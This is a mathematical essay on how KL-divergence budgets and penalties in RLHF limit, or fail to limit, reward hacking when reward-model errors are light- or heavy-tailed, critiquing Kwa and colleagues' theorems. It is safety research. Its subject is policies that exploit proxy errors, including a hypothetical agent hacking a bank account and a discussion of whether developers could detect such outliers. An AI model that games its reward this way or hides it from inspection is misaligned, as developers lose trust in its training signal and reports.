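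KL also adds up across separate replies. If a policy makes bad replies as likely as a budget of 0.1 nats per reply allows, each reply has a 1.2 percent chance of being bad, and a user who reads 100 replies has a 70 percent chance of seeing at least one bad one. Under the base policy, the chance of seeing a bad reply among 100 is 0.01 percent.

When D is an average over prompts, the bound applies only to the overall rate of bad outputs. A policy with D = 0.1 nats could match π₀ on 99 percent of prompts and use 10 nats on the remaining 1 percent. On those prompts, it could produce a bad output 76 percent of the time that π₀ produces one time in a million.

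### Measuring the divergence

All of this assumes that developers know D, but they have to estimate it from samples. The usual estimate, the mean log ratio over a batch of replies, is correct on average, but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that it varies widely and can be negative, although the true divergence never is.

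The policies that worry safety researchers are especially hard to measure in this way. For the worst policy at 0.1 nats, the divergence comes from the 1.2 percent of replies that are bad, and all other replies have a log ratio of −0.012. A batch of 50 replies contains no bad one about 55 percent of the time. The estimate is then −0.012 nats, and a developer would reasonably conclude that the policy had hardly changed.

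Amini and colleagues propose a better estimate. At each token of a sampled reply, it uses the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions, where the usual method uses only the log ratio of the token sampled from π. They prove that their estimate, like the usual one, is correct on average, and that its variance is never higher. In tests on GPT-2, tuned to write positive film reviews, it gave much steadier results. For the worst policy above, the improvement could be large. If every reply passes through the token that decides between harmless and harmful, and the policy otherwise follows π₀, one sampled reply is enough to measure the full 0.1 nats, whether or not that reply is harmful. But if the harmful option arises only after some rare opening, a modest sample may still miss it.

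### When the guarantee is strong

The bound is weak, but it requires very few assumptions. Like the quantilizer's cost bound, it holds regardless of the reward or how the optimizer found its policy. It also applies to every set of bad outputs at once, each with its own p, including sets nobody has thought of.

The bound becomes useful when p is extremely small and D, counted over the whole episode, is also small. For example, a specific harmful text of a hundred tokens, each of which the base policy would pick with probability one in ten, has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A policy with a total budget of 10 nats can produce that text at most 4.4 percent of the time, and with a budget of 0.01 nats the limit is about 1 in 22,000. A probability like 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is realistic for one particular text, but p must include every other text that would do the same harm, and that total may be far larger. An output that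 π₀ never gives stays impossible under any finite budget.

Other common measures of distance between policies are worse at keeping rare bad outcomes rare. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outputs. A limit of 0.01 on it lets any bad outcome reach about 1 percent, even one that π₀ never produces. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an agent maximizes reward under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, which is the wrong result if those actions exploit a flaw in the reward. Reversing the direction of KL causes a similar problem. A limit of 0.1 nats on KL(π₀‖π) lets a bad outcome reach 9.5 percent, however rare it was under π₀. The same limit in the usual direction, KL(π‖π₀), keeps a one-in-a-million outcome to at most 1.2 percent.

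A ceiling on probability also limits expected harm if the harm has a maximum. If no bad output causes more harm than C and the other outputs cause none, the expected harm is at most C times the ceiling on t. Without a maximum, a policy could stay under the ceiling and still have an enormous expected harm, because expected harm then depends on how quickly larger harms become rarer under π₀.

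## What a KL budget guarantees when errors are light-tailed

When larger harms become rarer at least exponentially fast under π₀, a KL budget limits the expected harm as well as its probability. The limit comes from an inequality that takes its name from the probabilists Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. For any quantity c that depends on the output, any λ > 0, and any policy π at divergence D from π₀,

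E_π[c] ≤ ( D + ln E_π₀[ e^(λc) ] ) / λ.

At λ = 1, this is the inequality we derived from the exponential tilting identity. Applying that inequality to λc and dividing by λ gives the general form, and we can then choose the λ that gives the lowest bound.

E_π₀[e^(λc)] is called an exponential moment. If c has a light upper tail, this moment is finite for small enough λ > 0. If the upper tail is heavy, the moment is infinite for every λ > 0, and a KL budget doesn't limit how high a policy's expected c can be.

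Even among light tails, the limit depends strongly on the shape. Suppose π₀ causes harm once in a million outputs, so that its expected harm is about one millionth in each row below:

| Size of the harm when it occurs | Largest expected harm at D = 4.6 nats |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.38 |
| Standard normal, ignoring the sign | 1.0 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 4.6 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ | No limit |

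A quantilizer at the same divergence would keep the expected harm to about 10⁻⁴ in every row. In the exponential row, the worst policy causes harm in only 0.2 percent of its outputs, but the average size of that harm is about 2,100, compared with 1 under π₀. A safer base policy doesn't help much here, because with exponential harms of mean 1, the expected harm can reach D however rare harm is under π₀, as long as it is possible.

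### Why reward grows with the square root of KL

The inequality becomes much simpler for a reward whose exponential moments are no larger than those of a normal distribution. Let μ be the average of U under π₀. The reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if ln E_π₀[e^(λ(U−μ))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ. Then

E_π[U] − μ ≤ D/λ + λσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2D)/σ, which gives

E_π[U] − μ ≤ σ√(2D).

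If U is normal with standard deviation σ, exponential tilting reaches this limit exactly. Quadrupling the budget only doubles the gain.

Before they had an explanation, researchers found in several sets of experiments, including those in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, that proxy reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling. Mroueh showed that this curve is a ceiling whenever the reward is sub-Gaussian under the base policy, so no training algorithm can exceed it. For best-of-100, the ceiling is 2.69σ, and the average for normal rewards is 2.51σ. Mroueh also gives a lower bound of the same form for best-of-n, which helps explain why rewards come so close to the ceiling. This lower bound holds for large n if the reward's upper tail is at least as heavy as that of a normal distribution.

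Rewards with fatter but still light tails can grow faster. Mroueh considers sub-gamma rewards, which include those with an exponential distribution. Their ceiling is σ√(2D) + bD, where b measures how slowly the tail falls. If U is exponential with mean 1, the best policy at 10 nats gains 12.6, compared with 4.5 if U is standard normal. Mroueh suggests choosing a base model with such a tail to raise the ceiling. This is good advice only if the tail comes from V, since the extra gain could equally well be error.

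*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) criticizes this result for giving only an upper bound, for assuming sub-Gaussian rewards, and for depending on the divergence of an optimal policy that developers don't have. It replaces the bound with an exact formula for the tilted policy π\*. The formula follows from U = β ln Z + β ln(π\*/π₀). Averaging both sides under π\* and under π₀, and subtracting, gives

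E_π\*[U] − E_π₀[U] = β ( KL(π\*‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π\*) ).

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. The paper states that the result places no restriction on the reward's distribution, but it requires the tilted policy to exist, so Z must be finite. The paper also gives a way to estimate the gain from base-policy samples and their scores, though this may take very many samples when the divergence is large. With normal rewards and D = 8, for example, half of the tilted policy's outputs score above a level that π₀ reaches only once in about 32,000 draws.

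### Limits on the change in true utility

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality applies to V as well as to the proxy. Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that if a quantity is light-tailed under the base policy, a bounded KL divergence keeps its average bounded, and the average returns to its base value as the divergence goes to zero. They show that the extreme case is an exponential tilt, then appeal to continuity. A more direct proof applies the inequality to V minus its base average, with λ = √D. Then D/λ is √D. For small λ, the logarithm of the exponential moment is about λ²/2 times the variance of V, so dividing it by λ gives about √D/2 times the variance. Both terms vanish as D goes to zero.

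This argument limits only how far V can rise. Limiting how far it can fall requires applying the inequality to −V, which works only if V's lower tail is also light. The definition of a light tail in Kwa and colleagues' paper covers only the upper tail, so their theorem as written needs this extra condition. The lower tail is the one that matters for safety, because it contains the disasters.

If V is sub-Gaussian with parameter s, the condition covers both tails, and

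|E_π[V] − E_π₀[V]| ≤ s√(2D).

This guarantee doesn't involve X, so it holds even when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed or the proxy rewards exactly the wrong thing. However, it limits gains in V as strictly as losses, and it allows large losses at ordinary budgets. At 8 nats it allows V to fall by 4s, which is what happens if V is normal and the proxy is −V.

The parameter s can also be much larger than the standard deviation. Suppose V is 0 for almost every output and −1,000 for one in a million. Its standard deviation is 1, but the smallest s that satisfies the definition is 190. With a KL budget of 4.6 nats, the bound allows an average loss of 577. The worst policy within that budget produces the −1,000 output 38 percent of the time, so it loses 380 on average. A developer who used the standard deviation as s would expect an average loss of no more than 3.

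We can't tell from either version of the bound whether training on U improves V. Mroueh gives a condition under which best-of-n sampling does. If the error is always between −ε and ε, the gain in V differs from the gain in U by at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the two policies. For n = 100 that is at most 1.89ε. So if U is standard normal and ε is 0.5, best-of-100 gains 2.51 in proxy reward and at least 1.56 in true utility. But a limit on the error of every possible output is a much stronger assumption than a light tail, and developers rarely have reason to think it holds for a reward model.

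### Independent errors

Optimization can also help when errors have no maximum, provided they are independent of true utility and have sufficiently light tails. If V and X are independent under π₀, the probability of a pair of values (v, x) is a product, and so is the tilting factor e^((v+x)/β). The tilted policy therefore gives the pair a probability proportional to

[ π₀(v) e^(v/β) ] × [ π₀(x) e^(x/β) ].

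The first factor doesn't involve the error. At a given β, the distribution of V is the same as if the developers had trained on V itself. Lowering β raises the average of V unless V is constant.

For example, let V and X be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variances 1 and 3. U then has variance 4, so σ = 2. With a budget of 8 nats, the proxy gain is 2 × √16 = 8, and tilting reaches it at β = 1/2:

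| Quantity | Variance under π₀ | Average under π | Share of D, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utility V | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Error X | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Proxy reward U | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Three quarters of the proxy gain is error, but true utility still rises by two standard deviations. Under a KL penalty with β = 1/2, V would rise by 2 with or without error in the proxy. Under a fixed budget of 8 nats, the error reduces the gain in V, because the policy uses 6 of those nats to raise X. Using all 8 to raise V would bring it to 4.

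Mroueh also gives an upper bound on the true gain from reinforcement learning, which is the proxy gain minus a term that measures how much the proxy overrates the outputs that the best policy for V would favour. If this overrating grows with distance from π₀, the bound can fall below the square-root curve, and Mroueh takes this to explain why measured true reward declines in experiments. But an upper bound cannot show that training helps, and Mroueh assumes the growth in overrating that produces the decline. In the example above, the bound is 5, while the actual gain in V is 2.

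Kwa and colleagues claim in Theorem 4 that if X and V are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the expected true utility of the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero. They leave independence out of the theorem's statement, but the heading above it and the discussion elsewhere in the paper make clear that they assume it. The printed proof is circular. It splits the outputs at the median proxy reward, bounds E[V] from below by a sum that includes half of E[V] itself, and then takes that half to be infinite, which is what the proof is supposed to show.

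Exponential tails, which count as light under the paper's definition, cause a more serious problem. Suppose V is standard normal and X is exponential with mean 1. Then Z is infinite when β ≤ 1, and the proxy reward minus the penalty has no maximum, so there is no optimal policy and no limit as β goes to zero. When β > 1, the tilted policy exists and its average V is 1/β. As β falls toward 1, the average error and the divergence both go to infinity, while the average V stays below 1.

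The same thing happens under a KL budget. At 10 nats, the policy that maximizes the proxy raises the average error from 1 to about 13 and true utility from 0 to 0.92. A larger budget can add at most another 0.08 to true utility. Without error, 10 nats would raise true utility by 4.5. True utility stays above its base value, so this isn't catastrophic Goodhart. If the distributions are swapped, with V exponential and X normal, true utility goes to infinity as β falls toward 1.

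A correct version of Theorem 4 needs X and V to be independent and both to have finite exponential moments at every λ, a condition that normal distributions satisfy but exponential ones do not. By the factorization, for any level k, tilting multiplies the weight of outputs with true utility V above k + 1, relative to those with V below k, by at least e^(1/β). As β goes to zero, almost all the probability therefore moves to outputs with V of at least k. This is true for every k because V has no upper limit.

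Selecting only outputs with U above a threshold t works similarly. In their Theorem 6, Kwa and colleagues assume that X and V are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and that the chance of X exceeding t + 1 becomes negligible compared with its chance of exceeding t. The average V of the selected outputs then goes to infinity with t. An output with V = v passes only if X exceeds t − v, so each extra unit of true utility reduces the error it needs by one unit, which makes it far more likely to pass when the threshold is high. An exponential error with mean 1 doesn't meet the condition on X, because an extra unit of V makes an output only e times as likely to pass, however high the threshold.

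### Errors that depend on true utility

Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to defend. Kwa and colleagues write that it seems to be violated in practice, and they suspect this is why true utility can decline in training even when reward models look light-tailed. Outputs that exploit a reward model's errors may also have features that people dislike. One of the researchers calls the assumption "pretty unrealistic" in a comment on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post with an earlier version of their results, and adds that there is no obvious way to weaken it.

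For jointly normal V and X, dependence is easy to analyse. Tilting by e^(λU) raises the average of V by λ times the covariance of V and U. With λ = √(2D)/σ, the gain is

ρ s √(2D),

where s is the standard deviation of V and ρ is the correlation between true utility and proxy reward under π₀. In the example with variances 1 and 3, ρ is one half, which gives 2 at 8 nats, as before.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied the same distributions with selection above a threshold m. They found that the average of V grows in proportion to m even when V and X are correlated. Among the selected outputs, the correlation between V and U goes to zero, but they call this "benign" Goodhart because the goal V still improves. They conclude that dependence between V and X does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light.

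This conclusion relies on their assumption that V has a larger variance than X, which makes ρ positive. If V has variance 1, X has variance 3, and their covariance is −1.5, then ρ is −0.5. An 8-nat budget then raises proxy reward by 4 and lowers true utility by 2, although both tails are as light as before. Developers would have a fair chance of noticing the problem before training, because the proxy already tends to rank outputs from π₀ in the wrong order.

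Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample that would be harder to notice. V is standard normal. When V is between −1 and 1, X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise X is zero. The proxy is right on average at every level of true utility, its error has a light tail, and it makes no errors at all on the best outputs. The table compares it with an independent error of variance 4:

| | Error of variance 4 everywhere | Error of variance 4 only where V is between −1 and 1 |
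|---|---|---|
| Correlation of V and U under π₀ | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Average V when U exceeds 10 | 2.1 | 0.57 |
| Average V when U exceeds 100 | 20 | 0.96 |
| Average V with a KL budget of 8 nats | 1.8 | 0.48 |

The second proxy looks slightly better under the base policy, but optimizing it achieves far less. An output with V above 1 has no error, so it can score above 100 only if its true utility is above 100, which a standard normal variable almost never is. A normal error with standard deviation 2 reaches such values far more often, though still very rarely, so nearly all the selected outputs have V of at most 1. When the error is independent, selection succeeds partly because the proxy overrates good outputs as often as mediocre ones.

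Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of V in this example as the threshold rises. The limit is 1, because among outputs with V between −1 and 1, those near 1 need the least error to pass. True utility therefore levels off one standard deviation above its base value instead of falling back to it. The limit would be 0 if the error occurred only where V is between −1 and 0, and selection would then gain nothing over the base policy. If the error occurred only where V is between −2 and −1, the limit would be −1, and the selected outputs would be worse than those of the base policy. As β goes to zero, exponential tilting has the same limits.

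## Why a KL budget fails when errors are heavy-tailed

When the error is heavy-tailed, no KL budget above zero limits the proxy reward a policy can reach. Kwa and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, and any positive M and ε, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the first is less than ε. Applied to the error X, the theorem implies that a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward while staying so close to π₀ that its true utility hardly changes.

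### The proof

Let p(t) be the probability that X exceeds t under π₀, and let μ be the mean of X. For any constant c and threshold t greater than c, we can build a new policy from π₀ by raising the total probability of outputs with errors above t from p(t) to c/t and lowering that of all other outputs to 1 − c/t. Within each group, outputs keep the same relative probabilities as under π₀.

Let m₁ be the average error among outputs above the threshold and m₀ the average among the rest. The new policy moves c/t − p(t) of probability from the lower group to the upper one, so the average error rises by

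(c/t − p(t)) × (m₁ − m₀).

Since m₁ is more than t and m₀ is at most μ, the average error rises by more than (c/t − p(t)) × (t − μ) for large t. This product equals c plus terms that go to zero as t grows, because t × p(t) goes to zero when the mean is finite. So the average error rises by at least about c, however large t gets.

This is the policy that reached the ceiling for rare bad outcomes, with p(t) raised to c/t, so its divergence is

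D = (c/t) ln( (c/t)/p(t) ) + (1 − c/t) ln( (1 − c/t)/(1 − p(t)) ).

For large t, c/t is above p(t), which makes the second term negative. The first term is at most (c/t) ln(1/p(t)), because c/t is below 1. Hence

D ≤ (c/t) ln(1/p(t)).

Because the tail is heavy, for any a > 0, p(t) exceeds e^(−at) once t is large enough. Then ln(1/p(t)) < at, so D < ac. Since a can be arbitrarily small, D goes to zero as t grows. Choosing c larger than M − μ, and then t large enough, proves the theorem.

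The proof works because errors of size t add c to the average even if they occur with a frequency of only c/t. The KL divergence this requires is that frequency times the log of the probability ratio, and with a heavy tail the log grows more slowly than t. If X is exponential with mean 1, ln(1/p(t)) is exactly t and the divergence stays near c nats at every threshold, while if X is normal, the log grows like t²/2 and the divergence increases with t. The tail doesn't have to be a power law for the proof to work. If the chance of exceeding t is e^(−√t), adding 100 to the average error takes 0.94 nats at t = 10⁴ and 0.099 nats at t = 10⁶.

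### A power-law example

Suppose the chance that X exceeds t is 1/t² for t ≥ 1, so that the average error under π₀ is 2, and let c = 100. The last column assumes that true utility is normal with standard deviation 1, and uses the limit √(2D) from the previous section:

| Threshold t | Chance of a larger error under π₀ | Chance under π | D, in nats | Rise in average error | Largest possible change in V |
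|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 0.13 | 200 | 0.51 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 200 | 0.06 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 200 | 0.007 |

The average error rises by 200, not 100, because errors above t average 2t under this power law. Raising true utility by 200 would take 20,000 nats.

A policy can raise the average error without limit by making extreme errors slightly more likely. If it raises the probability of errors above a threshold t to 1/√t, the average error rises by 2,000 at t = 10⁶ and by 200,000 at t = 10¹⁰, while the KL divergence falls from 0.02 to 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues illustrate their theorem this way with a Student t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails.

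At t = 10⁶, the policy behaves like π₀ in 9,999 outputs out of 10,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests that an agent trained to maximize its expected wealth might use the remaining output to hack its bank account or cause hyperinflation.

### From errors to language models

Theorem 1 is about the distribution of a number, while a language model chooses tokens. Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 3 carries the result over under three assumptions:

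- Each action leads to exactly one next state. For a language model, the action is a token and the next state is the text with that token added.
- The reward depends only on the final state, which is the complete reply.
- The reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean when replies come from π₀.

For a given prompt, the proof multiplies the probability of each complete reply by a factor that depends only on whether the reply's reward exceeds t. Replies with equal rewards have the same factor, so by the chain rule the divergence between the old and new distributions of replies equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of rewards. This divergence is small by Theorem 1.

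A policy that writes one token at a time can produce this distribution. After any partial reply, the policy gives each next token the probability that token has among the reweighted replies that begin with that text. The product of these probabilities over a whole reply is the reply's intended probability. The theorem's statement limits the divergence per token, but its proof limits the total over the whole reply, which is the D used here.

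The assumption about next states matters for agents that act in the world. A lottery may have heavy-tailed prizes, but an agent that buys tickets can only choose how many to buy. It can't make the jackpot 100 million times as likely, so it can't use the construction. A reward that depends on luck after the agent acts may therefore be heavy-tailed even if the agent can't exploit the tail. The blog post leaves random environments for later work.

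Kwa and colleagues combine this result with Theorem 2, which limits how much the mean of a light-tailed quantity can change at a given KL divergence. In their Corollary 1, true utility is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed. Catastrophic Goodhart can then occur: as the KL divergence goes to zero, the expected proxy reward goes to infinity while expected true utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. The result doesn't require the error X and true utility V to be independent.

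True utility V can even fall if its lower tail is heavy. For example, suppose X follows the power law above and V = −X/2, so that the proxy reward is X/2. The policy at 0.0017 nats then raises proxy reward by 100 and lowers true utility by 100, which shows that a policy with a tiny KL divergence can still do large harm.

### No best policy under a KL penalty

Under a heavy-tailed reward, the penalized objective E[U] − βD has no upper limit for any β, since E[U] can be made as large as we like while D goes to zero. With β = 1,000, the policy with threshold 10⁶ gains 200 and incurs a penalty of only 1.7. With β = 1,000,000, the policy with threshold 10⁸ incurs a penalty of 22. A stronger penalty only raises the threshold at which the gain exceeds the penalty.

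So no policy with finite expected reward is optimal, because another one always scores higher. This matches the failure of the tilting formula, whose normalizing constant Z is infinite at every β. Theory that describes RLHF by its optimal policy therefore doesn't apply, and the result of training depends on the algorithm, the outputs it happens to sample and when the developers stop it.

### The same result in risk management

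Banks and insurers worked on this problem before AI researchers did. They fit a model to past losses and, because it may be wrong, also ask how large the expected loss could be under any model within some KL distance of it. The mathematics is the same, though the shift in distribution comes from uncertainty about the true model rather than from an optimizer.

In *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures*, Dey and Juneja (2012) started from a Pareto distribution, which has a power-law tail, and looked for the distribution with a given higher mean that is closest to it in KL divergence. They found that none exists, because distributions with that mean can have arbitrarily small divergence from the Pareto. In *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, Breuer and Csiszár (2013) proved more generally that if a loss has no finite exponential moment, the worst expected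 loss within any positive KL radius is infinite.

This result is a slightly stronger version of Theorem 1 from eleven years earlier. Kwa and colleagues' definition requires p(t) to outgrow every exponential at all large thresholds, whereas Breuer and Csiszár's condition also covers tails that do so only at some thresholds. Breuer and Csiszár also use a different proof, in which they cut off the most extreme losses, tilt the remaining distribution exponentially by a small amount, and then let the cutoff grow while the tilt shrinks to zero. Kwa and colleagues cite none of this work and seem to have found the result independently.

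Breuer and Csiszár also analyse a case on the border between light and heavy tails. Suppose a reward is at least 1 and has a density proportional to e^(−x)/x⁴. Its tail is light, so every KL budget limits the average reward. But tilting the distribution by e^x removes the exponential factor and leaves a heavy tail, and this uses only 0.15 nats of the budget. A policy can use any further budget on rare extreme rewards, as in Theorem 1. Each extra nat raises the limit on the average by 1, but no policy reaches the limit.

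*What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) showed that every KL ball around a lognormal or power-law distribution, however small, contains distributions with no finite mean. For example, suppose the error under π₀ exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t ≥ 1. A distribution that exceeds t with probability 1/t has an infinite mean, but its divergence from π₀'s error distribution is only 0.31 nats. A policy whose error follows this second distribution in one of every 1,000 outputs, and which otherwise follows π₀, also has an infinite average error, at a divergence of at most 0.0003 nats. So if we allow infinite averages, the penalized objective has an infinite maximum, but too many policies reach it, whatever their true utility, for it to be useful in choosing between them.

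In *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) study reference models that engineers use to estimate, for example, the extreme winds a skyscraper must withstand. They proved that every KL neighbourhood of the reference model contains a distribution whose chance of exceeding t is at least a constant divided by the square of ln p(t), where p(t) is the reference model's own chance of exceeding t. If the reference model follows a power law, this bound falls so slowly as t grows that worst-case averages can be infinite, and they call such analyses "neither useful nor interesting".

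That attitude is reasonable for a risk manager, who can dismiss an infinite worst case because nothing pushes the world toward it. But reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward high reward, so developers can't dismiss the worst case as easily.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) restated the problem for RLHF in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* and traced it to the same missing exponential moments. They cite Kwa and colleagues as evidence that reward-model scores are heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues found the scores they measured consistent with light tails.

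### Rewards with a maximum

Real reward models have a highest possible score, so a penalized optimum always exists. The same problem then appears as a threshold. Suppose one output has probability p under π₀ and scores B more than every other output. Producing it every time gains about B in reward and costs β ln(1/p) in penalty, so this is better than staying at π₀ once

B > β ln(1/p).

Under exponential tilting, an output with base probability p reaches a probability of one half when its advantage B is almost exactly β ln(1/p). The probability rises abruptly around this threshold, from 0.7 percent when B is 5β below it to 99.3 percent when B is 5β above it. For an output that π₀ gives once in 10¹² draws, the threshold is 27.6β, or 2.8 points when β = 0.1. With the same β, the threshold for an output with base probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is 23 points.

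We can apply the same test to all outputs that score above t by checking whether t exceeds β ln(1/p(t)). With a heavy tail, it does for all sufficiently large t, whatever β is. Under the power law 1/t², this happens above about 90 when β = 10, and above about 1,460 when β = 100. If the scores follow this power law, a penalty of β = 10 prevents extreme outputs from taking over when the scores stop at 50, but not when they continue to 10,000. Developers therefore need to know how high scores can go compared with how rare they are, and a proof that the score has some maximum does not establish this.

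One example from Kwa and colleagues falls well below the threshold. They searched for token sequences that score highly with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the best one they found scored 2.24. Its log probability under the language model Llama 2-chat was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2-chat and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so producing it would be worthwhile only if β were below 0.002.

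When a large error passes the threshold, a fixed budget and a fixed penalty affect true utility differently. Suppose true utility V is standard normal and independent of the error, which is 1,000 on a set of outputs with total probability 10⁻¹² and zero on all others. Without the error, a budget of 8 nats would raise the mean of V by 4. With it, the policy that maximizes proxy reward uses almost the entire budget to produce the overrated outputs 31 percent of the time, and the mean of V rises by only 0.027.

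A fixed penalty with β = 1/4 would still raise V by 4, because V and X are independent and tilting therefore acts on each separately. But the policy would give an overrated output almost every time, and its divergence from π₀ would be about 36 nats. This is a good outcome only if the overrated outputs are as good as any others, which follows from assuming independence.

### Whether training would find such a policy

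Theorems 1 and 3 prove that some policies have huge proxy reward but no gain in true utility. They don't prove that every policy with huge proxy reward is like this, or that training leads to such a policy. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and think training with a fixed penalty would more likely send both the reward and the divergence to infinity, which could also let true utility rise without limit.

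A policy can also exploit errors and improve true utility at the same time. Suppose the KL budget is 8 nats, true utility V is standard normal, and the error X is independent of V and follows a power law. The policy can use 0.0017 nats to raise the average error by 200 and the rest to raise average V by almost 4. Or it can use the rest to lower average V by almost 4 and reach the same proxy reward by raising the average error slightly more, which takes almost no extra KL. Within this budget, any proxy reward above the base policy's is compatible with any average true utility between about −4 and 4, so developers who see only the proxy can't tell whether true utility has risen or fallen.

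Kwa and colleagues give three reasons to expect low true utility anyway. One applies when developers maximize a bounded function of the average reward, such as a sigmoid, minus a KL penalty. Once the average is very large, more reward adds almost nothing to the objective, so the remaining way to improve the objective is to reduce the divergence. All near-optimal policies are then close to π₀, and V, if it is light-tailed, is close to its base value. The argument is sound, but standard RLHF maximizes the average reward itself rather than a bounded function of it.

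Kwa and colleagues give another reason, which concerns a fixed budget. They imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits errors, and how large those errors are. To raise its proxy reward at a fixed divergence, it must exploit larger errors and compensate by doing so less often or by lowering quality. They argue that once the reward is already large, lowering quality allows a much greater gain in proxy reward than exploiting errors less often.

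The power-law example doesn't support this, because nothing in its objective favours sacrificing quality, V. Suppose a policy has a KL budget of 0.63 nats, uses 0.5 of them to raise V by one standard deviation, and uses the rest to produce errors above 10⁴ in 1 percent of its outputs. Its average error is about 200 higher than the base policy's. If it gives up the improvement in V and uses those 0.5 nats for larger errors, the gain in proxy reward increases to about 10¹³. But it can also reach 10¹³ while keeping the improvement in V, by producing larger errors in 0.2 percent of its outputs instead of 1 percent.

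The argument is much stronger when errors have a maximum. The policy can't make its errors any larger than that, so it can only make large errors more frequent, which uses KL budget that could have gone to improving quality. Quality then improves much less, as in the example where V rose by 0.027 instead of 4. Since every real reward model has a maximum score, Kwa and colleagues' conclusion about fixed budgets is probably right in practice, even though their reasoning doesn't establish it for unbounded errors.

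Their last reason is that extreme optimization of an imperfect proxy tends to reduce true utility when X and V compete, for instance for limited resources. This seems plausible, but it is an assumption about which outputs have large errors, and the theorems don't depend on it or support it.

A commenter on the blog post pointed out that reinforcement learning has to sample extreme, high-reward outputs in order to reinforce them, and that developers could easily spot such outliers in the rewards. One of the researchers agreed and changed a claim that detection would be "impossible" to "difficult". How difficult it is depends on what developers look at. Someone who reads 1,000 random outputs from the policy at 0.0017 nats has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing unusual, but someone who sorts a large enough sample by reward will find scores above a million at the top.

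Sampling limits what training can find. In the power-law example, the largest error in a million draws from π₀ is typically around 1,000, so early training would almost certainly not sample an error above a million. It could still get the same rise of 200 by making errors above 1,000 occur in 10 percent of outputs. This requires a KL divergence of 1.06 nats, which is far more than 0.0017 but well within the budgets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used in their experiments on style. If the policy kept the base proportions among those outputs, its next million samples would probably include errors in the hundreds of thousands. Training could therefore reach very rare errors in steps, although developers would have many chances to notice.

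The researcher's remaining worry was that future systems might work out high-scoring actions without first trying them in training, perhaps by simulating situations internally. Developers would then have no outliers to inspect. This scenario is more speculative than the theorem, and the proof gives no evidence about how likely it is.

### How good the overrated outputs are

At a small divergence, a light-tailed V stays near its base value regardless of how it is related to the error, but at larger divergences the relation matters a great deal. Following up on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work, Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the independence assumption and constructed a case where optimization drives the goal to its minimum.

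In their construction, the goal V is exponential with mean 1, and large discrepancies X tend to occur where the goal is small. With one choice of their parameters, the discrepancy follows the same power law as above, exceeding t with probability 1/t², and the goal averages 1/t² among outputs whose discrepancy exceeds t. The opposite case is just as easy to construct. Setting V = 2 ln X keeps the same two distributions but makes the most overrated outputs also the best.

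In the table, the cautious policy produces an error above a million in 1 of 10,000 outputs, with a KL divergence of 0.0017 nats. The extreme policy produces an error above 1,000 in every output, with a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. V averages 1 under π₀ in every row.

| Relation between V and X | Average V, cautious policy | Average V, extreme policy |
|---|---|---|
| Large errors where V is small (Majka and El-Mhamdi) | 0.9999 | 0.000001 |
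| Independent | 1 | 1 |
| V = 2 ln X | 1.003 | 14.8 |

In all three rows, the average error is about 202 for the cautious policy and 2,000 for the extreme one, and V and X have the same distributions under π₀. So knowing both tails isn't enough to predict true utility at 13.8 nats. The cautious policy is useless in every row, but only the extreme one can do serious damage when V is light-tailed.

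If V is also heavy-tailed, even a small divergence can move its average far from the base value. One of the researchers said that in this case true utility "could be anything", including infinitely good or infinitely bad. A commenter concluded that theory predicts nothing about real systems without further assumptions. The researcher expected errors to have heavier tails than utility, since reward hacking often produces very high scores, and thought the result would depend mostly on how good the outputs with the largest errors are. The researcher considered an outcome that the reward overrates by ten trillion points unlikely to be good.

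## Selecting the highest-scoring outputs under heavy-tailed error

Heavy-tailed errors can also make optimization fail when it involves no KL divergence, so the failure doesn't depend on KL letting a policy multiply the probability of its most overrated outputs almost without limit. Kwa and colleagues study a method that samples from the base policy π₀ and keeps only outputs whose proxy reward U is at least a threshold t. They suggest it as a model of a satisficing agent, which picks at random among all actions that are good enough. A quantilizer does the same thing, with q equal to the probability that U reaches t under π₀. As t rises, heavy-tailed errors eventually cancel all the benefit of selection.

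### Why true utility returns to its base value

Theorem 5 in the same paper concerns the average of V among the selected outputs as t grows. It makes three assumptions:

- X and V are independent under π₀, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a large x about twice as often as one error does.
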